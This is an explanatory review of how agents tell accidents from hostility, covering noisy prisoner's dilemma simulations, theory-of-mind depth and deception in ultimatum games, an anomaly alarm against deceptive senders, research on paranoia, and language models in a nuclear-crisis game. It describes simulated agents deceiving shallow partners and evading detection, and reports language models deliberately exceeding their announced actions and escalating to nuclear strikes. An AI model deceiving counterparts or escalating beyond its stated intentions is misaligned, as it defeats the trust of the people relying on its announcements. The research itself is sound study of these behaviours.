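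The new agent instead uses a POMDP whose hidden states are the four combinations of intended moves and whose observations are the four combinations of executed moves. Let ε be the probability that noise flips a move. If both players intend to cooperate, the agent observes mutual cooperation with probability (1 − ε)², defection by a given player alone with probability ε(1 − ε), and mutual defection with probability ε². At 10% noise, these probabilities are 81%, 9% and 1%.

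The designers tell the agent these probabilities, but it has to learn how likely its partner is to intend cooperation after each combination of intentions. It never sees the partner's intentions, so it records its own inferences instead, and a wrong inference can distort later ones.

Both agents choose their moves by *active inference*, a method from theoretical neuroscience. Each agent looks a few rounds ahead and scores every plan by the payoffs it expects, plus what it expects to learn about the partner's current intention and usual responses. Learning matters because an agent that never cooperates can't find out whether its partner would reciprocate.

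### When a defection is more likely to be an accident

Let p be the probability, just before a round, that the partner means to cooperate. The partner can then appear to defect in two ways. It may mean to cooperate and have its move flipped, which has probability pε, or it may mean to defect and succeed, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − ε). Bayes' rule gives

P(meant to cooperate | defected) = pε ÷ (pε + (1 − p)(1 − ε))

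This is more than one half when pε is greater than (1 − p)(1 − ε). Multiplying out the second expression gives 1 − ε − p + pε, and cancelling pε from both sides leaves

p > 1 − ε

A defection is probably an accident if deliberate defections are rarer than accidents. Mahadew and Shock say the agent "forgives" a defection when this condition holds. The table applies the rule to rounds that follow mutual cooperative intent, using the values of p that agents had learned after 500 rounds against their own copies.

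| Noise | p needed to forgive | p learned | Probability that a defection was an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.954 | 52% |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.907 | 52% |
| 15% | 0.85 | 0.761 | 36% |

At 10% noise, for example, the two products are 0.907 × 0.1 = 0.0907 and 0.093 × 0.9 = 0.0837, and 0.0907 divided by their sum, 0.1744, is about 0.52. More noise lowers the trust required for forgiveness, because accidents become a better explanation. But between 10% and 15% noise, the trust the agents learned fell much further than the trust required.

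Even the forgiving agents were close to the threshold for retaliating. They gave a 48% probability to a deliberate defection, and at that probability an agent that considered a miss 10% worse than a false alarm would have done better to retaliate. The rule also describes only the agents' beliefs. They choose their moves by scoring plans, so which side of the threshold their beliefs fall on does not by itself determine what they do.

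An agent that plans several rounds ahead can look at a run of moves instead of judging each one alone. Mahadew and Shock consider k defections in h rounds and compare two explanations. Either the partner meant to cooperate in every round, which has a prior probability of pʰ, or it was hostile in every round, which gets all of the remaining probability. The odds that the partner was cooperative are then

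(pʰ ÷ (1 − pʰ)) × ((1 − ε) ÷ ε)^(h − 2k)

The agent forgives as long as these odds are greater than 1. Taking logarithms and solving for k gives the largest number of defections that it will forgive:

k* = ½ × (h + ln(pʰ ÷ (1 − pʰ)) ÷ ln((1 − ε) ÷ ε)), rounded down

At 10% noise and over five rounds, pʰ is 0.907⁵, or 0.614, so the prior odds that the partner is cooperative are about 1.6 to 1. If the partner defects twice in five rounds, these odds are multiplied by 9, which makes it 93% likely to be cooperative, and the agent forgives it. If the partner defects three times, the odds are divided by 9, which lowers the probability to 15%, and the agent does not forgive it.

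| Noise | Probability of five cooperative intentions in a row | Defections forgiven in five rounds | Chance of forgiving a partner who always means to cooperate | Chance of forgiving a partner who always means to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.790 | 2 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.614 | 2 | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| 15% | 0.255 | 2 | 97.3% | 2.7% |

The last two columns hardly change with noise, and Mahadew and Shock conclude that the agents remain good at telling noise from hostility. The second column changes much more. At 15% noise, a partner will probably defect on purpose at least once in five rounds.

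This conclusion depends on comparing only two kinds of partner, a friend who always means to cooperate and an enemy who always means to defect. That leaves out a partner who deliberately defects once in five rounds. If the partner's intention instead varies independently from round to round, with p at 0.907, two defections in five rounds leave only a 26% chance that the partner meant to cooperate throughout, compared with 93% under the two-way comparison. The rule can therefore tell a friend from an enemy, but not one accident from one deliberate defection. In an appendix, Mahadew and Shock report that allowing for mixed intentions lowers the limit by at most one defection, but this check is hard to rely on because its limits are lower than those in their main results.

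People can be similarly patient when they have more to lose from repeated retaliation. In Rand and colleagues' games where players' intentions were hidden, an estimated 57% of participants followed conditional strategies that tolerated at least one defection when the benefit from cooperation was 8 points, compared with 18% when it was 3.

### Playing against fixed strategies

Mahadew and Shock had each kind of agent play against tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift and a copy of itself. They ran 30 games of 5,000 rounds for each pairing, at noise levels from 0 to 25%.

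Against tit-for-tat, inferring intent helped at most noise levels and did no harm at the highest. At 10% noise, the intent-inferring agent and tit-for-tat both cooperated in about 70% of rounds, which is close to the maximum. A player who always meant to cooperate would succeed in 90% of rounds, and tit-for-tat's move would come out as cooperation in 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so both would cooperate in 74%. But the gain over the rival agent was modest. In shorter games that the researchers used to choose settings, the average scores of the two selected agents differed by at most 0.05 points a round.

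At 10% noise, the intent-inferring agent's probability of cooperating rose to about 0.9 between about rounds 15 and 25, because it expected cooperation to reveal how tit-for-tat responds. Once it had learned this, the expected payoffs were enough to keep it cooperating. The rival agent moved towards cooperation much more slowly. It couldn't separate noise from its partner's behaviour, so it kept expecting to learn more.

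The agent's model doesn't keep track of the agent's own accidents. Its hidden state records what both players meant to do, but tit-for-tat copies what the agent actually did. Suppose both players have been meaning to cooperate and tit-for-tat now defects. Either noise has just flipped tit-for-tat's move, or it flipped the agent's move a round earlier and tit-for-tat is retaliating. The first has probability (1 − ε) × ε and the second ε × (1 − ε), so they are equally likely under the model. But the agent saw its own last move. If that move was a cooperation, tit-for-tat's defection must be an accident, and if it was a defection, tit-for-tat must be retaliating. Adding the agent's last executed move to the state would let the model distinguish the two cases, at least against an opponent the agent knew to be playing tit-for-tat.

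Correctly inferring intent also isn't enough to make an agent cooperate. When Mahadew and Shock removed the information terms, neither agent achieved mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat in more than 20% of rounds once there was noise, and the intent-inferring agent did slightly worse than the other one. Agents that planned only one round ahead almost never cooperated with tit-for-tat at low noise, whether or not they inferred intent. Defection always earns more in the current round, so even an agent that knows its partner is friendly will defect if it ignores the future.

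Cooperation with win-stay, lose-shift partners collapsed at every noise level above zero, but the agents' scores stayed high. Both kinds of agent learned to exploit that strategy by defecting every time, which earns as much as mutual cooperation. The intent-inferring agent scored slightly less because its trust in the partner delayed the exploitation. Cooperation can therefore fall because agents exploit a partner, without any retaliation or misunderstanding.

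The researchers also tried the Stag Hunt, where two hunters get 4 points each for catching a stag together and 2 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 1 and the other gets 3. Inferring intent made little difference, and cooperation declined gradually as noise increased. Mahadew and Shock explain that nobody gains by cheating a cooperative partner, so it matters less whether a defection was deliberate. It still matters somewhat, since hunting the stag is the better choice only if the partner is more than 50% likely to do the same. Mistakes may do less damage in the Stag Hunt because moderate trust is enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

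### Accurate suspicion that began with an accident

Pairs of intent-inferring agents both cooperated in about 80% of rounds at 5% noise, clearly more than pairs of rival agents did. At 10% noise, they both cooperated in 60% of rounds, about as often as the rival pairs. At 15%, they did so in 25% of rounds, less often than the rival pairs, whose cooperation declined gradually as noise increased. Results at intermediate noise levels varied widely between games because some pairs kept cooperating while others fell into mutual defection.

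Mahadew and Shock explain the collapse as a chain of beliefs. We can follow it with the values that the agents had learned at 15% noise, judging one move at a time:

1. **An accident.** A and B both mean to cooperate, but noise flips B's move. A puts the probability of an accident at only 36%.
2. **Retaliation.** A now thinks that B probably meant to defect, so A defects on purpose.
3. **A correct reading.** B also gives an accident only about a one-in-three chance. It concludes that A's defection was deliberate, which is true, and retaliates.
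4. **Another correct reading.** A sees B defect in reply and gives only an 18% chance to an accident. This time B did mean it.
5. **Lasting damage.** Both agents add these hostile moves to their records. This lowers p, so they are less likely to forgive the next accident.

At 10% noise, a chain of retaliation is harder to start. An agent still considers a single defection slightly more likely to be an accident than not, and only a second one in a row lowers the probability of an accident to 47%. Over 5,000 rounds, B's moves go wrong twice in a row about 50 times, but B would then forgive A's first deliberate defection too, so many of these incidents could end without a feud.

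In the paper's words, the spiral is "not a failure of inference but a consequence of its accuracy". That describes steps 3 and 4 well, but not the mistake that triggers them. A decided that B was hostile when B had meant to cooperate. This was a false alarm, although A may have reasoned well from what it knew. The attributions that continue the feud are accurate, so better inference from step 3 onwards would not end it.

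B's reading in step 3 is also incomplete. B is right that A meant to defect, but A did so because it believed B had defected first. The agents' model has no separate state for retaliation, so it treats a retaliator as a cheat. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* that a player can't distinguish justified retaliation from selfishness without considering what the other player believes.

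In one example, Alice and Bob can each give up 1 point so that the other gets 3. If Alice opens by keeping her point, Bob concludes that she is probably selfish. If she keeps it after Bob has kept his, he thinks she is about as likely to be reciprocating as to be selfish. A program called the Bayesian Reciprocator reasons as Bob does. It values another player's payoff to the extent that it thinks the other player does the same.

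In simulated evolution with varied games of nine rounds, the reciprocators outcompeted selfish players as long as fewer than 30% of actions went wrong. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, they sustained cooperation at higher error rates than tit-for-tat, win-stay, lose-shift and several other fixed strategies did. This suggests that the collapse found by Mahadew and Shock is not inevitable when two players infer each other's intentions. But the comparison is loose, because the reciprocators care about cooperative partners by design, while Mahadew and Shock's agents care only about their own payoffs and what they can learn. The reciprocators also started with a correct list of the kinds of player they might meet. They coped less well when players saw different things: in games where players relied on watching how others behaved, selfish players won once observers misread 7.5% of actions.

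### How much depends on the way the agents learn

Each of Mahadew and Shock's agents assumes that its partner follows a fixed rule. Tit-for-tat does, but another learning agent changes its behaviour in response to the first agent's moves, so the speed of learning matters a great deal. The table shows how often both players cooperated when agents planning five rounds ahead played copies of themselves in the shorter, 1,000-round games.

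| Agent | Updates its model every | No noise | 5% noise | 10% noise | 15% noise | 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infers intent | 5 rounds | 98% | 16% | 17% | 11% | 8% |
| Infers intent | 50 rounds | 92% | 82% | 74% | 37% | 13% |
| Uses executed moves only | 5 rounds | 98% | 16% | 4% | 3% | 6% |
| Uses executed moves only | 50 rounds | 92% | 62% | 58% | 45% | 32% |

Updating one-tenth as often raised cooperation between intent-inferring agents from 16% to 82% at 5% noise. Mahadew and Shock explain that frequent updates exaggerate the effect of chance runs of accidents on p. Cooperation also collapsed at 5% noise among the fast learners that used only executed moves and had no concept of intention. Cooperation can therefore collapse suddenly even when agents don't judge each other's intentions.

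Slow updating may only delay the loss of cooperation. With the same settings and 10% noise, intent-inferring agents cooperated in 74% of rounds in the 1,000-round games but 60% in the 5,000-round games. At 15% noise, the rates were 37% and 25%. Some of the difference may be chance, since there were only five 1,000-round games at each noise level.

The program by Au and Nau fits the same pattern. It waits to check whether a defection persists before revising its model of the partner. Most of its versions cooperated with each other in a tournament with 10% noise. Au and Nau also entered a program that learned about its partner from weighted averages and had a rule for forgiveness, but didn't wait to rule out noise. It finished around 30th in three of the five runs and around 70th in the other two, far behind the best versions of the first program.

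The agents' starting beliefs have an even larger effect at high noise. Mahadew and Shock had some pairs start out believing that the partner would reciprocate cooperation and others believing that it would defect. The last row shows how often both moves would come out as cooperation if both players always meant to cooperate.

| Starting belief | 5% noise | 10% noise | 15% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
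| No preference | 79% | 62% | 26% |
| Partner will reciprocate | 87% | 80% | 71% |
| Partner will defect | 89% | 71% | 14% |
| Maximum that noise allows | 90% | 81% | 72% |

Noise of 15% ruined cooperation among the agents with neutral starting beliefs, but the agents that expected reciprocity hardly ever retaliated. They cooperated in 71% of rounds, when the maximum possible was 72%. The threshold between 10% and 15% noise is therefore partly a result of the neutral starting beliefs and not a general limit on inferring intent.

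Mahadew and Shock place the threshold where pʰ drops below one half. Their predictions closely match the observed rates of cooperation (0.61 against 0.60 at 10% noise, for example), but they note that three data points can't confirm the formula. The values of p also come from the same games, so a low p may be a result of lost cooperation as well as a cause. If p were the same for all agents, cooperation among those planning ten rounds ahead should already have collapsed at 10% noise, since 0.907¹⁰ is only 0.38. But in the shorter games they cooperated as much as those planning three or five rounds ahead. They may have learned a higher p, but the paper does not report their values.

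Some of the cooperation between copies may not be reciprocity. Agents that planned only one round ahead almost never cooperated with tit-for-tat, but those that updated slowly and inferred intent cooperated with their own copies in 82% of rounds at 5% noise. The earlier model by Demekas and colleagues suggests that this happens because identical agents tend to make the same move at the same time. Each learns that its own cooperation goes together with the other's, even though neither can influence a simultaneous choice. Noise makes their moves match less often, which could account for part of the collapse in cooperation.

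It is also hard to say how much of the benefit at low noise comes from representing intentions. The researchers told the intent-inferring agent the true noise rate but not its rival. They argue that the rival could not have used the information because it has no variable for intention. But they also mention that a rival whose starting beliefs reflect the noise recovers much of the advantage, though it learns less accurately. Outside a simulation, an agent would have to estimate the noise rate, and a poor estimate can cause false alarms. If the true rate is 10% and the agent believes it is 5%, then with p at 0.907 it will put the probability of an accident at 34% instead of 52%.

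Because the game allows only two moves, the experiments can show how retaliation spreads but not whether it becomes more severe. Changing the agents' starting beliefs while keeping the noise and payoffs the same comes close to a direct test of whether attribution matters. But an agent that expects reciprocity has two reasons to keep cooperating after a defection. It is more likely to consider the defection an accident, and it expects its partner to return further cooperation. Showing the agents each other's true intentions, as Rand and colleagues did with people, would help separate these reasons, but Mahadew and Shock did not include such a condition.

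## Can reasoning about other minds make an agent too suspicious?

An agent that considers what its partner believes can recognise justified retaliation, as the Bayesian Reciprocator does, but it can also imagine a scheme behind a harmless move. *Theory of mind* is psychologists' term for modelling another agent's beliefs, goals and intentions to explain or predict its actions. The Bayesian version is planning in reverse. A planner looks for the action that best serves its goal. An observer who sees only the action uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each possible goal is. The likelihood of a goal is the probability that a planner with that goal would have acted that way.

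*(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) simulates this kind of reasoning in the *iterated ultimatum game*. In each of 12 rounds, a sender gets 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as offered, and if it refuses, neither gets anything.

The simplest receiver considers three kinds of sender, all equally likely at first. One makes random offers. The other two are selfish. They nearly always open by offering nothing, and they raise their offers only when the receiver refuses. One of them insists on keeping a tenth, and the other insists on keeping half. Suppose offers go up in tenths, so a random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers 9% of the time. With the paper's settings, a selfish sender opens with an offer of a tenth only about once in 22,000 games.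 An opening offer of nothing therefore lowers the probability that the sender is random from 33% to 4%, while an opening offer of a tenth raises it to 99.9%.

The receiver then refuses low offers from a selfish sender, because refusals lead that sender to offer more. It accepts whatever a random sender offers, since refusing wouldn't affect that sender's offers.

### Why a shallow reasoner can't see through a deeper one

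Researchers rank such agents by their *depth of mentalising*. An agent at depth −1 reacts to events without modelling other agents. An agent at depth 0, like this receiver, assumes that others are at depth −1. An agent at depth 1 assumes that others are at depth 0, so it can work out what they will conclude from its actions. An agent at depth 2 expects others to work out what it will conclude from theirs.

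A depth-1 sender can repeat the receiver's calculation and see how to exploit the receiver. The sender first offers between 0.1 and 0.4, which convinces the receiver that the offers are random, and then offers very little. The receiver keeps accepting because a random sender is as likely to produce a run of low offers as any other particular sequence.

More observations don't help the receiver, because Bayes' rule can only divide belief among the senders on its list, and none of them chooses offers based on what the receiver believes. To add a sender that does, the receiver would have to model a sender that models the receiver, which would make the receiver a depth-2 agent. An even deeper sender could then exploit this depth-2 receiver. No agent in this hierarchy can have a complete model of everyone who might be modelling it, because that model would have to contain itself. The receiver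 misses the adversary because its list doesn't include one, just as leaving a fault off the list of causes led to a false alarm in the earlier supplier example.

### An alarm for behaviour that fits no model

The receiver may still notice that something is wrong. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, use this idea to protect shallow agents. In their version of the ultimatum game, deceptive senders kept 40% to 70% more than an unprotected receiver expected. Their defence is called ℵ-IPOMDP. An IPOMDP, or interactive POMDP, is a POMDP whose hidden state includes the other agent's character and beliefs, and the ℵ (the Hebrew letter aleph) stands for an added alarm and a fallback policy. After each offer, the receiver does the following:

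1. It simulates many games against each kind of sender on its list.
2. It compresses the real sequence of offers with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, and does the same to the simulated sequences. A sender who keeps repeating one low offer produces a sequence that compresses unusually well.
3. It compares its total income with the range of incomes in the simulations.
4. It permanently removes from the list any kind of sender that fails either check.
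5. If at least one kind remains, it plans as usual. If none does, it ignores its beliefs and refuses every offer until the game ends.

Game theorists call this last policy a *grim trigger*. It hurts both the receiver and the sender, but a depth-1 sender can predict it and will try to avoid triggering it. In the simulations, deceptive senders still posed as random, but they had to vary their offers and leave the receiver with a plausible income. With one choice of settings, the alarm reduced the ratio of the sender's income to the receiver's by more than 40%. The sender that insisted on keeping half the money played only when the settings were lenient.

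The alarm relies on the receiver seeing its own income, and the victims of the undetectable attacks described earlier could not see theirs. A sender that perfectly imitated a random sender would escape detection but gain nothing from the deception.

A smaller gap does not always raise the receiver's income. Against the less demanding deceiver, some alarm settings leave the receiver with less than half of what it would earn without an alarm. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that the result may be fairer but less lucrative.

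They also tested the alarm in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The players are randomly assigned one of two games, which they play for 12 rounds. One player chooses a row and the other a column. The row player gains the amount shown, and the column player loses it.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
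| Game 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose the row player knows that they are in Game 1. The column player has to infer this from the row player's choices, because neither player sees the payoffs until the end. A naive row player chooses the top row, which earns 2 on average if all columns are equally likely, compared with 2/3 for the bottom row. A depth-0 column player correctly infers Game 1 from this choice and picks the middle column, where it loses nothing. A depth-1 row player therefore opens with the bottom row, as if they were in Game 2. This deceives the column player, who picks the left column and loses 4. In the simulations, this deception produced an average gap of 7 points between the players, when the largest possible gap in one round is 8.

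A depth-2 column player expects the bluff, so it picks the right column and wins 2 points whenever the row player chooses the bottom row. The researchers then gave the alarm to the bluffing row player, which couldn't see its income and so could check only the pattern of its opponent's moves. When the alarm went off, the row player switched to the max–min rule, which guards against the worst case. In Game 1 this rule selects the top row, where the player can do no worse than 0. The column player responded with the middle column, and both scored 0. The alarm therefore protected the bluffer by making it choose the row an honest player would choose.

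### What a false alarm costs

An honest row player in the zero-sum game would lose nothing from a false alarm, because the fallback is what it would have done anyway. In the ultimatum game, however, a false alarm can lose the receiver much of its expected income. A random sender offers half of the money on average, so a receiver that accepts every offer can expect 6 units over 12 rounds. If a false alarm after the fourth round makes it refuse the rest, it loses 4 of those units. Alon and colleagues found that strict settings did make the receiver reject truly random senders, and that no single combination of settings worked best against every sender.

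Short records make such mistakes more likely. After three offers, a random sender can have used at most three of the 11 possible amounts, so its record is far from the even spread expected in the long run. The researchers suggest a tolerance that changes with the length of the record, but a 12-round game never provides much evidence.

The alarm also doesn't show why a sender fits none of the models. The sender may be deceptive or have a fault that makes it repeat the same number, or the receiver may have a poor model of random senders. Even an unexpectedly generous sender can trigger the income check. The receiver treats the sender as hostile in all these cases. Alon and colleagues warn that an oversensitive alarm could produce "paranoid-like behaviour" in an agent that does no deep reasoning about others. They suggest replacing the yes-or-no alarm with a degree of confidence, and note that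 a warning shot might be enough where players can communicate.

### When a deep reasoner meets a simple partner

Reasoning more deeply about other minds is another defence against deception, but it can make an agent too suspicious. Suppose you wave at a friend in the street and the friend doesn't wave back. Your friend may not have seen you. With more imagination, you might decide that your friend saw you and ignored you, or even followed you there to upset you by ignoring you. *Between Prudence and Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) reported that agents with too sophisticated a theory of mind lose both trust and reward. Alon and colleagues' 2024 paper on paranoia gives a fuller account.

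In that paper, a depth-2 receiver knows that a depth-1 sender may pretend to be random, so it is also suspicious of senders that really are random. It takes an average of five rounds to recognise one, while a depth-0 receiver takes two.

This delay has little effect on the receiver's income. The receiver loses much more when it meets one of the simple selfish senders, which aren't among the types of sender it considers. Their low opening offers don't look like those of a depth-1 sender pretending to be random, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random and accepts them. Because the sender raises its offers only after a refusal, the receiver never learns that refusing works. Suppose that, in a twelve-round game, six refusals would raise the offer to half a unit. A receiver that held out would collect 3 units in the last six rounds, while one that accepted a tenth of a unit every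 round would collect 1.2 units in total.

The researchers call this a model of paranoia, but that term describes the delay better than the loss. The receiver that loses money mistakes a responsive partner for noise. It does not suspect a plot, and it gives in instead of retaliating.

Allowing for execution noise can reduce suspicion even in an agent that reasons deeply. When Alon and colleagues made all the agents choose much more erratically, the depth-2 receiver had reason to expect unintended errors. It therefore attributed the sender's random offers to such errors and no longer treated them as a disguise.

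The agent's underlying mistake is assuming that everyone else reasons exactly one level below it. An agent that considered several depths at once could recognise a simple partner, though the calculations would take longer. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of depth as part of a separate first step that an agent must take before reasoning about anyone's beliefs.

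### How a belief that someone is bad survives good behaviour

An agent can hold on to a suspicion without deep reasoning. *A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation* (Story, Smith and colleagues, 2023) models people who come to see somebody as entirely good or entirely bad. For each thing the other person does, the model infers an intention and a set of outside circumstances. For example, a friend who arrives late may not have wanted to come, or may have been stuck on a delayed train. The model also places the person in one of three categories: Bad, Good or a mixed one called Integrated. Its expectations of an Integrated person can change with experience, but its expectations of Bad and Good people are extreme and fixed.

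Once the model has classified someone as Bad, it attributes good behaviour to favourable circumstances or, as Story and colleagues note, to an ulterior motive. A short calculation shows how much this protects the belief. Suppose our supplier is 90% sure that a customer is a cheat, and the customer then starts paying on time. An honest customer would pay on time 90% of the time. The supplier may think that a cheat would do so only 10% of the time, or as much as 80% of the time to win a bigger order later.

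| On-time payments in a row | Probability of a cheat if cheats rarely pay on time | Probability of a cheat if cheats usually have a motive to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 50% | 89% |
| 2 | 10% | 88% |
| 3 | 1% | 86% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 85% |

In the last column, the customer would need to make 19 payments on time before the supplier thought it more likely to be honest than not, and one late payment would undo about six of them. The supplier applies Bayes' rule correctly, but it assumes that cheats pay on time almost as often as honest customers do, so each on-time payment is only weak evidence of honesty.

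In simulations by Story and colleagues, a model that gave the Bad category a prior weight of only 7.5% tracked another person's behaviour well until that behaviour worsened. The model then inferred that the person was Bad, and its estimates stayed pessimistic after the behaviour improved. Each further observation it interpreted this way strengthened the belief. Precise information about the circumstances almost entirely prevented this, because the model could no longer explain a kind act by assuming favourable circumstances. But when the researchers raised the prior weight to 25%, the model began to discount the information itself. For example, if it was told that the trains were delayed, it would in effect reject the report and conclude that a friend was late out of dislike.

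Story and colleagues then fitted the model to data from an earlier experiment with 20 people diagnosed with borderline personality disorder and 102 people without the diagnosis. People with the disorder may alternate between idealising and devaluing others. Participants watched two simulated characters choose between earning more money and sparing a third person electric shocks, and rated how nasty or nice each character was. The model with all three categories fitted the ratings better than one with only the Integrated category, and the estimated tendency to use the extreme categories was higher in the group with the diagnosis (p = 0.021). But participants had no information about the characters' circumstances, so the experiment couldn't directly test whether they explained away good behaviour. Earlier experiments of this kind also found that people generally revise their opinion of a badly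 behaved character faster than their opinion of a well-behaved one, so a rigid bad impression is not the usual pattern.

### Is paranoia about people or about change?

Paranoia in people is the unfounded belief that others intend to harm them, and it ranges from passing thoughts to delusions. Some psychologists explain it as a problem with reasoning about other people. *Paranoia, self-deception and overconfidence* (2021) describes, but doubts, one such account, in which paranoia comes from an overactive mechanism that evolved to detect threats from hostile groups. The rival explanation is that paranoid people expect the world in general to be volatile, and that this makes them suspicious of others.

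*Paranoia as a deficit in non-social belief updating* (Reed, Uddenberg and colleagues, 2020) tested the second explanation with a game that involved no other people. Players chose among three decks of cards. At first, the best deck won 90% of the time, the next 50% and the worst 10%, and the odds moved between decks whenever a player had chosen the best one in nine out of ten turns. The researchers tested 32 people in a laboratory and 307 online. After a win, the 73 online players with high paranoia scores switched decks 12% of the time, compared with 6% for the others. Estimates from a fitted learning model suggested that the more paranoid players expected more volatility from the start and were quicker to interpret a surprise as a change in the odds. Rats given repeated doses of methamphetamine, which can cause paranoia in people, showed a similar pattern in a similar task, although researchers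 cannot tell whether rats feel persecuted.

The evidence for the extra switching is stronger than the evidence for its explanation. The differences in the fitted model were clear in only one of the four online versions of the game, and that version had only 16 highly paranoid players. Reed and colleagues also checked the model by simulating choices from each person's estimated settings, then estimating the settings again from those choices. The correlation between the original and new estimates was 0.19 for initial expected volatility, which was not statistically significant, and 0.31 for sensitivity to perceived change.

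Later studies have repeated the basic result. *Paranoia and belief updating during a crisis* (2021) replaced the decks with three potential collaborators who could raise or lower the player's score. More paranoid people switched more often after wins with both decks and collaborators, as one would expect if the problem isn't specific to people. However, the two versions used data from different years. In *Different learning aberrations relate to delusion-like beliefs with different contents* (2024), excessive switching was associated with a person's level of paranoia, while being at high clinical risk of psychosis made no difference by itself.

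The best comparison, *The computational relationship between reinforcement learning, social inference, and paranoia* (2022), gave the same 693 people both kinds of task, a card game and a version of the dictator game, in which a partner decides how to divide some money. In the dictator game, more paranoid people were less certain how their partner would behave and more rigid in attributing harmful intent. In the card game, they chose more erratically and stuck with worse cards. Erratic choices in the card game were related to people's initial expectations of harmful intent in the dictator game. This supports the idea that paranoid people have a general difficulty with uncertainty, but sticking with worse cards is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are too ready to see change.

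Other evidence links paranoia to how people interpret ambiguous events. *Reduction in social learning and increased policy uncertainty about harmful intent* (2020) cites several experiments in which paranoid people needed less provocation to attribute harmful intent in ambiguous exchanges. In *Trait paranoia shapes inter-subject synchrony in brain activity* (2018), a brain-imaging study, participants followed a story with ambiguous social events. Two brain regions responded more strongly to those events in more paranoid people, but the regions' response to the rest of the story was unrelated to paranoia. These findings don't show that paranoid people think too deeply about others' minds. *How does insecure attachment lead to paranoia?* (2022), a systematic review, found only a few small studies of that link, and they suggested there was none. Alon and colleagues have proposed testing it by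 having people play the ultimatum game against computer partners programmed to reason at different depths.

The two explanations may each cover a different part of paranoia. An expectation of change can explain why somebody leaves a winning deck, but not why they think a person is out to get them. *Models of Dynamic Belief Updating in Psychosis* (2022), a review, describes a study that compared emoji faces with card decks. Delusion-prone participants felt that the stimuli were sabotaging them, yet they learned about the faces in the same way as about the decks. This suggests that an expectation of change and a belief that others intend harm can occur separately. Almost all of this research is correlational, so it can't show whether uncertainty leads to suspicion or suspicion to uncertainty. It also provides little evidence about retaliation, because a player who distrusts a deck can only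 choose another one.

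## Do language-model agents recognise an opponent's accident and own up to their own?

Researchers also put language models, the programs behind chatbots, into games where players can threaten, apologise or strike back. The models can write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can read how a model explained its opponent's last move. That explanation may not be what produced the decision, however.

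### A nuclear crisis with random accidents

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not their numerical values, which included 125 for announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game.

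Before acting, each model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next action and announced an action of its own, which it was free to change. After the turn, the opponent saw both the announced action and the actual one.

Whenever a model chose an action worth 125 or more, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of pushing that action one to three rungs up the ladder. The chance rose with the risk of miscalculation, which the models rated as low, medium or high. The simulation revealed the accident only to the side that had it, while the opponent saw only the more aggressive action. Unlike the noise in the prisoner's dilemma experiments, this execution noise never turns a hostile move into a friendly one.

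Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. They affected 7% of all actions and roughly one in six of those at the nuclear level. The side Payne designated as the aggressor had 34 of them, probably because it took nuclear-level actions more often. In two games, an accident raised GPT-5.2's chosen action to the game's maximum of 1,000, from 950 in one and 725 in the other. Both games ended on that turn, so nobody could respond.

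### Did the opponents misread the accidents?

Payne concludes that the models committed the fundamental attribution error by blaming the opponent's character for something that circumstances had caused. The evidence is two quotations from different games, each written after an accident by Claude. In one, GPT-5.2 described an opponent with "a consistent escalation bias" whose announcements were unreliable. In the other, Gemini wrote that Claude had done more than it announced in four of the previous five turns and was therefore "willing to shatter international norms".

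Neither quotation mentions the possibility of an accident. But Gemini was judging a run of five turns. Even if each of Claude's actions had carried the maximum 15% risk of an accident, the chance of four or more accidents in five turns would be about 0.2%. Claude almost certainly exceeded its announcements on purpose at least once, so Gemini was right about Claude in general even if it was wrong about the latest turn.

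The models also had little reason to suspect accidents, because the instructions that Payne reproduces don't warn that an opponent's action might be unintended. A model that had suffered an accident itself could have inferred that its opponent might suffer one too, but Payne doesn't compare how leniently models with and without that experience judged their opponents.

The information the models did receive suggested that overshoots were intentional. Each turn, they saw a record of what the opponent had announced and what it "chose" over the last five turns, with a warning beside any major overshoot. The largest overshoots at the nuclear level also went onto a separate list of "significant past deceptions". Each entry on this list lost about 15% of its weight per turn, so it still had about a fifth of its original weight after ten turns. The simulation assigned these labels by comparing announcements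 with actions, and Payne's description mentions no exemption for accidents. One side's briefing also described the opposing leader as erratic and prone to dramatic escalation.

The models' interpretations may show a bias, or they may show that models believe what their instructions tell them. Similarly, if our supplier's accounting program marked every missing payment as "theft", a clerk might wrongly suspect the customer when the bank had lost a payment, but it would be odd to blame the clerk's psychology.

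### How often an overshoot was an accident

A well-informed opponent would also consider how often its rival deliberately exceeds its announcements. As in the games with intent-inferring agents, a hostile move is probably an accident only when accidents are more common than deliberate hostile moves. Payne reports how often each model's action exceeded its announcement by at least 50 points, but not how many of these overshoots were accidents.

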